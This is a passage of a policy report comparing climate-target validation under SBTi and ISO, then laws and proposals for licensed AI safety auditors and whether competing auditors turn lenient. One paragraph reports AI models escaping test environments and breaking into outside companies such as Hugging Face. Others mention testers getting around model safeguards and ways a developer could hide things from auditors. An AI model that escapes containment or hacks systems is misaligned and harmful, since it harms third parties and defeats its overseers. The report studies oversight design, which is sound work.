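| Does nothing until 2026, then keeps to the budget | 6.75% | 1.44 million tonnes |
| Does nothing until 2026, then follows a straight line to 2050 | 3.75% | 1.92 million tonnes |

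The third row is calculated from the budget. By 2026 the company has used 600,000 tonnes and has 840,000 left for 24 years. Residual emissions of 10,000 tonnes a year use 240,000 of that, leaving 600,000 for emissions above the residual level. During a steady decline from 100,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, emissions exceed the residual level by an average of 45,000 tonnes a year, so the decline can last 600,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 13.3 years. The company must therefore cut annual emissions by 6,750 tonnes each year. Had it started in 2020, a yearly cut of about 3.6 percent would have been enough.

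SBTi is much more forgiving of the delay. A company normally has to use the most recent year with complete data as its base, and the straight line to 2050 starts there. A company that waited until 2026 would have to cut 3.75 percent a year instead of 3 percent, and would end up a third over the budget in the example. SBTi argues that recent data reflect a company's current structure and that each new base year continues its path to net zero rather than restarting it. The required annual percentage rises as 2050 approaches, but under the straight-line method the company never has to make up for what it emitted while it waited.

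ISO's advantage depends on the draft's rule for base years. The example assumes the company must count its emissions from 2020. Suppose it could instead choose 2026 as its base year and receive a new budget of 14.4 times its annual emissions. The straight line to 2050 would then use 1.32 of its 1.44 million tonnes, and the budget would require no more than SBTi does. If many companies did that, their combined emissions would exceed the global budget.

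Under ISO's draft, companies in some countries may also get more time. They can use their country's net-zero date or, if it has none, a date based on its income level. India's national target is 2070, so an Indian company might have twenty years longer than under an SBTi net-zero target. ISO justifies this as fairness to poorer countries, and adjusts the pathways for countries' different dates. SBTi instead exempts many companies in poorer countries from Scope 3 targets and recommends that companies in rich countries aim for net zero well before 2050.

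For a company in a rich country, ISO's performance level for Scope 1 is probably the higher of the two if the budget counts past emissions. ISO acknowledges that methods for turning pathways into Scope 3 targets are still developing, so it is too early to say which standard will require steeper Scope 3 cuts.

### Missed targets and removals

SBTi expects companies to pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis, which means doing everything necessary and appropriate within their control or influence and explaining any obstacles. A company that has done this can set a new target even if it missed the last one. If the company in the example made no cuts between 2026 and 2031 either, its next straight-line path would require a yearly cut of about 4.7 percent instead of 3.75 percent.

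Best efforts are hard to judge from outside, because a validator has to decide what a company could have done. SBTi intends to publish minimum progress criteria for companies that want to renew their targets. If set high enough, these criteria would prevent a company from repeatedly missing its targets while keeping SBTi's approval.

ISO's draft sets firmer limits on missed targets. A company that misses an interim target may keep its claim for up to three years while it returns to its pathway. It can do this at most twice, and not consecutively, and must say publicly that it is in an adjustment period. If it overshoots by more than the permitted amount, it must withdraw the claim. During the adjustment period, it may have to finance climate projects, and buying carbon credits is one possible remedy. Credits cannot meet a target under either standard, but under ISO's they can help a company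 that has missed one keep its claim.

Both standards require removals to balance residual emissions at net zero, and ISO's draft adds interim milestones for removals. SBTi plans to make larger companies support removals equal to 1 percent of their emissions in 2035, rising in a straight line to 100 percent by their net-zero year. A larger company with a 2050 net-zero target that emits 200,000 tonnes in 2040 would have to support removals of 68,000 tonnes that year. SBTi calls this requirement illustrative and will review it in the next major version, so companies cannot yet be sure it will apply.

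The definition of residual emissions leaves some room for leniency. ISO defines them as whatever a company cannot eliminate by its net-zero date after taking every technically and economically feasible step. SBTi derives them from pathways and mentions about 10 percent or less for Scope 3, although NewClimate points out that the new version sets no maximum share. Under ISO's draft, an examiner who accepts a company's view of what is economically feasible could let that company keep emitting much more than a competitor.

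### Who judges the company

ISO's neutrality principle, part of its directives for writing standards, allows ISO 14060 to require validation and verification but not to require that they be independent. A company may use its own staff (first party), a customer (second party) or an outside body (third party).

Letting companies check themselves weakens some of the draft's toughest rules, because a company would have to find that it had overshot its budget by too much and then withdraw its own claim. Internal checking may still help a company judge whether its plan makes sense, but it gives outsiders little protection.

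A customer that checks a supplier's plan is more detached than the supplier, but it may also want a favourable result. For example, a supermarket may have an SBTi target to increase the share of its suppliers that are in transition. If SBTi accepted ISO claims as evidence of transition, and the supermarket checked its suppliers itself, each plan it approved would bring it closer to its target. SBTi could avoid this problem by accepting only independent checks, but it has not yet said which outside standards it will recognize.

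Laws that require independent checks, such as the European Union's coming rule on claims about future performance, would stop companies from relying on their own approval. Companies could still shop for lenient validators unless the laws also changed who chooses and pays them. Accreditation should exclude incompetent validators, but FSC's accredited certifiers still differ widely in rigour.

Under SBTi's standard, only an "SBTi-recognized validation body" can approve a target, which SBTi defines as a body it has formally contracted. SBTi could therefore contract validators other than its subsidiary, SBTi Services, but a company could not bring in its own. If SBTi contracted several validators, it could prevent certifier shopping by assigning them to companies.

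Category A companies can still choose who checks their data, as long as the provider is accredited and has no interests that could influence the result. The provider must check their base-year data and later their progress, but only to "limited" assurance, which involves less checking than "reasonable" assurance. A lenient provider could make a missed target appear met. For example, a company with an 18.75 percent reduction target might cut its emissions from 100,000 tonnes to only 90,000. If the provider overlooked 10,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions in the target's final year, the company could report 80,000 tonnes and appear to have met its target.

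SBTi's checking is stricter overall, because a company cannot choose who judges its target and a larger company cannot check its own data. It is also stricter than under the old standard because, as NewClimate notes, SBTi will now assess companies' progress as well as approve their targets in advance. But neither standard includes the central payment or random assignment of auditors used in the Gujarat experiment.

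### Hourly matching and NewClimate's criticism

SBTi's most visible retreat between its consultation draft and the final text concerns clean electricity. Companies usually match their electricity use with clean power over a whole year. Suppose a factory uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day, and buys the output of a solar farm that generates 30 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. Annual matching treats all the factory's electricity as clean. Hourly matching counts only the 80 megawatt-hours it uses while the sun is shining, or 33 percent, because it runs on whatever the grid supplies for the other sixteen hours.

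The earlier draft would have phased in hourly matching for large electricity users from 2030. The final version only requires companies to report the percentage of their electricity that they match hourly in each grid region where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year. Companies can also earn public recognition by matching at least 50 percent until 2030, 75 percent until 2035 and 90 percent after that. The factory in the example would have to disclose its 33 percent and would not qualify for recognition.

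NewClimate Institute calls the change a missed opportunity, because hourly matching encourages investment in clean power for the hours when it is scarce. SBTi agrees that hourly matching is generally preferable but says practices are still developing, and it plans to call for evidence on how to use it when setting targets. Other electricity rules became stricter. Clean power must now normally come from the region where the company uses it, and from a plant built or upgraded within the previous fifteen years, with exceptions for some existing contracts.

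More broadly, NewClimate argues that SBTi's approval no longer distinguishes leaders from companies that do the minimum. It compares H&M and Shein, two fashion companies with approved targets. H&M has promised to cut its emissions by 56 percent by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein's renewable electricity promise covers only its own operations, although its value chain produces 95 percent of its emissions. Its 2030 target would let its emissions more than double from their 2021 level.

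SBTi approved both companies' targets under the old standard, so the targets show a weakness that existed before Version 2.0 and that the new version may not fix. If a fast-growing company's emissions triple before its base year, a 25 percent cut still leaves them at 2.25 times the original level. That growth would count against a budget that started in 2020, but not under SBTi's preference for a recent base year.

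Version 2.0 gives outsiders more to compare. Companies must report the method, coverage and exclusions of each target, and agree to let SBTi display relevant details on its public dashboard. An investor who looked up two clothing companies could see that one had promised to cut emissions and the other only to sign up suppliers. NewClimate suggests a "Gold" validation for the best targets, which would make the difference visible at a glance. SBTi already uses similar levels for companies that fund climate projects beyond their own targets.

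SBTi's main defence is that the old approach left companies with targets they could not meet. Starace writes that companies set targets in good faith, then ran into suppliers they could not control and technologies that were not ready. SBTi's chief technical officer, Alberto Carrillo Pineda, told S&P Global that the update was meant to move companies from setting targets to carrying them out. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, calls the new approach "more pragmatic".

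Version 2.0 is stricter than the old version about separate scopes, transition plans, assured data and progress, but more lenient about how companies set Scope 3 targets and what happens when they miss them. SBTi surveyed 323 companies and tested the standard with 50 before publishing it, so its clients had plenty of opportunity to ask for flexibility. But ISO's standard did not yet exist as an alternative, and SBTi reports record numbers of submissions in 2024 and 2025. Any pressure to be lenient more likely came from companies that might have missed or abandoned their targets than from companies moving to a rival.

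## Laws and proposals that create AI safety validators, 2019 to 2026

SBTi and ISO can judge only the companies that come to them. Some legislators want a stronger arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), in which government licenses private validators and AI developers must hire one. Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed this in a December 2019 preprint. By September 2026, Illinois had required yearly outside audits of large developers starting in 2028, California had passed a voluntary scheme for recognizing validators, and Congress had a bill that was closer to the 2019 proposal.

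### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Legislators and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, especially at the pace AI changes. But if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private experts end up deciding questions of value that Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should decide, such as how much risk to accept in return for more efficiency.

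They would therefore split the work between government and private regulators. Government sets the required outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome, and government audits them afterwards. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

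Suppose a government allows banks no more than 5 fraudulent payments in 10,000. One private regulator might require monthly reports and staff training, while another might build software that samples each bank's payments automatically. Both could keep their licences if the banks they oversee stay within the limit, and banks would probably prefer whichever cost them less. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in better regulatory technology, which they doubt the public sector would build.

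Unlike an FSC certifier, a private regulator in this design would both set the detailed requirements and check whether companies meet them, so a company choosing between regulators could shop for a lenient standard and a lenient certifier at the same time. A logging company can avoid oversight altogether by giving up its FSC label, but a company regulated under this design could not opt out.

### How the idea became the IVO

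LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* links Hadfield's work to a similar proposal by Dean Ball, who called it "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation that calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill.

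Fathom's approach made verification voluntary, an important change to the design. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an explainer in the Minnesota House of Representatives' files, describes a "gold standard" seal that developers could earn by meeting an IVO's criteria. States could add legal protection to make the seal more attractive. At a panel in February 2026, Shana Mansbach of Fathom said a company might want the seal for clearer legal liability, access to insurance, and an advantage with cautious buyers such as school superintendents (Digital Watch Observatory's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026)).

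According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators later removed the presumption, the attorney general's role, the three-year terms and the certification of models. LawAI describes the bill as having failed, but the governor signed a much reduced version in September 2026.

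Other states are trying the idea on a smaller scale. LawAI reports that Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. Certificates from these IVOs would help companies in court but not fully shield them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to also require an outside audit.

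The duty applies to developers of such models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer hires the auditor and must show it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Penalties under the Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

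The auditor checks only whether the developer complied with its own framework. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that answers more than 50 of 100 dangerous questions about biological weapons, and then releases a model that answers 40. A second developer sets its limit at 20 and releases a model that answers 25. An auditor who looked only at compliance would criticize only the second developer, although its model is less dangerous by this measure.

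In ISO's terms, this is mostly verification, because the auditor checks what the developer has done. Judging whether a limit of 50 is low enough would be validation. Climate standards also leave companies some choice of target, but SBTi sets a minimum. Illinois prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but largely lets developers decide how strict to be.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying how to measure them. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety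 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An IVO may charge a market rate to the developer it assesses, but it may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse the systems that IVOs assess. The original legal protection has been reduced to one sentence, which makes an audit carried out under a standard the agency has identified "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. A judge or jury could consider the audit and still find against the developer.

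AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must first join a public registry. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Designation as an IVO will be a recognition of expertise in addition to this mandatory registration. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry.

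The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened one safeguard before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some independence rules, since the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

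Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. California will have a registry and criteria in place if it later makes audits compulsory.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that they turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in House committees.

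The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of check, depending on a developer's size. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill counts an event as catastrophic if a model contributes materially, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage.

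Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO that puts the chance at 3 percent gets an expected loss of $60 billion and fails the model. (The figures are invented, and the bill does not prescribe this calculation.) Two IVOs applying the same standard can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree slightly about a probability that nobody can measure well.

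The IVO would report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

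An unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, would apply to developers that fail to retain an IVO, deny it access, neglect their reports or mislead the government. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation when developers must take corrective action.

The Under Secretary would license IVOs and would have to revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved methods or let them become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

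The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. A reassessment by a different IVO would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, although the bill does not require random checks.

Under the bill, the compliance auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The section on IVOs contains no such rule and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

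IVOs would also gain broad protection from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may encourage organizations to take on the work, but it would remove most of the legal liability for careless assessments, so the threat of losing the licence would matter much more.

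The bill could displace the Illinois audit if Congress passed it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois must also identify federal requirements that are equivalent to its own or stricter, and that meeting those could satisfy the Illinois law.

### The statutory schemes side by side

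The table treats the two checks in the FRONTIER Act separately, because they ask different questions.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; hiring an IVO is voluntary | Pending | Pending |
| Who writes the criteria | The developer, on subjects set by law | IVOs propose methods; the state sets criteria for designation | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Congress defines the outcome; the IVO proposes tests for federal approval |
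| Who picks the validator | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer, under rules still to be written |
| Who licenses it and can withdraw the licence | The law sets conditions on competence and independence | The Government Operations Agency, for both designation and registration | No licence; the auditor must show competence | The Under Secretary, who must revoke it in listed cases |
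| What becomes public | A summary and redacted report | The agency's criteria and details of registered auditors; the audit report goes to the developer | A summary and redacted report | A summary and redacted report; the government can see the full version |
| What the developer gains | Compliance with the law | Evidence it can use in court | Compliance with the law | Compliance with the law, and a favourable opinion it can show to others |

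Developers choose their own validator under every law and bill in the table, and LawAI criticizes this. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments comes closest to giving that choice to someone else.

### Promises by the companies

Some developers have also accepted outside checks voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

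Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators might notice problems that a yearly auditor would miss, but no licensing body enforces either promise. Illinois would still require a yearly audit from 2028 if a company abandoned its promise.

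### Who could do the work

No organization yet holds a federal licence or a California designation, because neither scheme is operating. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist.

Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They name three specialist organizations, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and say that leading cybersecurity and audit firms also have much of the expertise. In their view, the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The two views are compatible, since a few groups may know how to test a model even if there is no agreed way to audit a whole company.

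Freedman and Hadfield support their case with two incidents that became public in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time, but an IVO with access to the same records could have found them without waiting for Anthropic to look, if it knew what to search for.

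The same evaluators already test models from several developers. METR has measured models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on a common set of tasks, and in August 2026 it published an investigation of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models when developers release them. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the February panel that the institute's testers needed only minutes to get around those safeguards in early 2025, but seven to ten hours with the latest models. One evaluator can therefore compare rival developers, although testing a model's safeguards is a smaller job than judging everything a company does to control risk.

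Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, but the bill's sponsors evidently expect that few may be available at first. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, so they would never have to hire one if no suitable organization applied.

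## Whether competing AI safety validators would become lenient

Licensing schemes for AI validators have not started, so no developer has yet left a licensed validator for a more lenient one, and predictions about leniency draw mostly on other industries. However, people who already test AI models report some pressure to be careful about what they say.

### Why developers might reward leniency

LawAI objects that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, which would give IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects IVOs to enforce the legal minimum and compete on speed and price. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which would have lost business by refusing top ratings to packages of risky loans. Those agencies were also certified by the government, but the penalties came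 about a decade late and never threatened their survival.

Buyers might not correct this leniency. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because they could lose the building. But Scholl argues that some buyers of AI might prefer a loosely checked developer, because they would expect it to concentrate on useful features and other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

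A lenient validator can also win clients who aren't looking for leniency. Suppose a specialist group offers difficult tests for catastrophic risks, and a large consultancy offers a broader but shallower check. A developer's managers may trust the consultancy because they know its work in other industries. Having just adopted one standard, they may not want to adopt a second. The stricter group then loses the client even though the two standards are compatible.

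The evidence from AI itself is mainly about evaluators' dependence on developers for access to their models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who worked on California's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her that they watch what they say so that developers will invite them back. This is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that anyone softened a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure on evaluators, who may avoid findings that would jeopardize the cooperation they need to test a developer's next model.

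Several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, pay should not depend on results and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that a developer can still influence evaluators through its control over their future access. He adds that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a much better-paid job during an evaluation.

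Developers' staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### Licences, graded audits and disclosure

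Advocates of licensed verification anticipated the problem. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, acknowledges that private regulators might help their clients cheat. It says government must monitor results and be ready to suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that skimp to win business. Rivals would also have a reason to expose cheating. Fathom likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate.

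The threat of revoking a validator's license is weak if the government learns of bad work only after a catastrophe. Rivals could help catch it earlier only if they could see enough of each other's work, much of which is confidential. A licensing body might also hesitate to revoke a license when few other validators exist. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain.

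Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities. This would prevent a developer from grading itself, but the developer could still pick its tester. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in the industry, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a regulator whose staff had none could still fear losing a client.

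Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from which outsiders could tell how thorough an audit was. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of tests, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
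| AAL-3 | Continuous access to all the company's activities | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, checks on the hardware and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

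With such levels, an auditor could not present three weeks of testing as a full inspection. But two AAL-2 audits could still differ in rigour, and a developer could shop for the lowest level its customers would accept. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard contracts and an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would expose a lenient auditor more directly than counting the problems it reports.

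They think banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but found too little evidence to recommend one. Some of them have an interest in the market for audits. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an auditing institute whose funders include Fathom and an AI insurer, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

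### A model of auditors and AI companies

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, built a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which auditors choose to be high or low quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company but earns 1 unit less than a low-quality one, which catches nobody. The government cannot tell the two apart, but companies know their auditor's quality before they decide how safely to work. Cutting corners lets a company develop its system faster, so a company with a low-quality auditor often benefits from doing so.

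The government can pay auditors in two ways. A "bounty" gives them 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment gives every auditor 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed.

Suppose companies behave safely only when they have a good auditor. The good auditor then catches nobody, so it earns no bounty and ends up 1 unit behind a bad auditor. Under the vigilant payment, the good auditor keeps its 1.2 units while the bad one has to return them, so the good auditor finishes 0.2 units ahead. In simulations where auditors and companies copy their more successful peers, bounties produce almost no high-quality auditing. Vigilant payments sustain a good deal of it, although some auditors become complacent once companies are safe.

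This result is also a reason not to rank auditors by how many failures they catch, since an auditor good enough to deter recklessness would have few to report. Bova and colleagues also compared the market with direct government regulation. A government that was equally good at detection would deter more unsafe behaviour, but it would slow companies down even when the risks were too low to justify it.

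The model does not test whether letting companies shop for auditors makes the auditors lenient, because it matches companies with auditors instead of letting them look for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably, though they think some companies may pay for prestige. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a related model, also leaves out the possibility that developers move to a more favourable regime.

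The vigilant payment depends on a government that can find what auditors miss, and it works less well when there are few developers. The published version of *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) assumed 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the number of auditors to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of companies to about 10 weakened the benefits. The FRONTIER Act would probably require fewer developers than that to hire an IVO.

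### How AI differs from forests and bonds

In AI validation, as in the markets where researchers have found leniency, the client pays and outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of the check. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes do not name their evaluators. If the law required them to, outsiders could at least see which validator each developer used, whereas shoppers cannot tell from an FSC label which certifier was used.

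Each client matters much more to an AI validator than to a forest certifier. In other fields, auditors often regard a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A validator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent. The validator could take on other kinds of work to reach that number, but advising the developers it examines would create another conflict of interest.

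A shortage of validators reduces the pressure to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes its validator has few others to choose from, and a strict validator can more easily replace a lost client. Brundage and colleagues estimate that safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time to work on frontier AI. The shortage may not last, however, and Amuse on X warns in an opinion piece, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that long waits for a few approved assessors could keep new developers out of the market.

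Access matters more in AI than in forestry, where an inspector can visit the site after an audit. An AI evaluator may need unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal records, most of which only the developer can supply. Many evaluators are nonprofits with charitable funding, but a developer that pays them nothing can still influence them by withholding its next model. Laws that guarantee access, like the one in Illinois, address this pressure better than changing who pays them.

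Competition between AI validators would also differ from competition between product labels, because most people who use a chatbot will never compare validators. Large business customers and insurers might, and Brundage told Fortune that both could push developers to hire auditors. But a customer mainly wants to know whether a model will work safely in its own business. A biological attack aided by a model would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developer, much as a car's pollution harms people other than its driver. This removes one of the main checks on leniency in Lerner and Tirole's model, where users suffer from a bad product and can refuse to adopt it.

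Some AI audits will be compulsory, which is the strongest reason to expect a better result than in forestry. A developer covered by the Illinois law cannot avoid a strict audit by giving up a label, as a forest firm can, so stricter auditing need not reduce participation. The FRONTIER Act would extend this advantage to IVOs. OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. California's IVOs will still face the same problem as forest certifiers, because no developer has to hire one.

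Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. A developer that volunteers for one may be more willing to act on the assessor's findings.

### A strict validator loses a client

Suppose the law requires each of four developers to hire one of three licensed validators every year. An audit costs $1 million, close to the estimate for AAL-2. Validator A is strict and audits Developers 1 and 2. Validators B and C have one client each. A spends $1.2 million a year on staff and equipment regardless of how many audits it does, so its two audits leave it a surplus of $800,000.

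A reports a serious flaw in Developer 1's safeguards, and Developer 1 has to delay a release. The next year, Developer 1 hires C, which is more lenient. A's income falls to $1 million, and A starts losing $200,000 a year. If A saved its previous surplus, it can cover these losses for four years.

A's reputation is unlikely to recover in time. Outsiders know that Developer 1 changed validator, but they cannot judge who was right because the public report is redacted. If the flaw has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident each year, it would take 50 years on average for an accident to prove A right. Meanwhile, other developers may regard A as a validator that delays releases.

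So far the developer has only switched validators, and neither validator has changed its standards. A will face pressure to relax when it finds a similar flaw at Developer 2, because reporting the flaw may lose A its last client. Keeping quiet would risk its licence, but the licence is worth little if A is running at a loss. If A keeps quiet, a race to leniency begins. If A closes instead, the market's average rigour falls even though no validator has relaxed its standards.

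Now suppose a public body assigns the validators. Each year one validator gets two developers and the others get one each, and the validators take turns getting two. A then earns $1.33 million a year on average, which covers its costs whatever it finds. Drawing lots separately for each developer would be riskier, since any given validator would have no clients in about 20 percent of years ((2/3)⁴).

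Assignment would also help A's reputation. Developer 1 might be assigned to B the following year, and if B found the same flaw, its report would confirm A's finding without an accident. B could report the flaw without risking the loss of a client. But Developer 1 could still delay or limit A's access unless the law prevented it.

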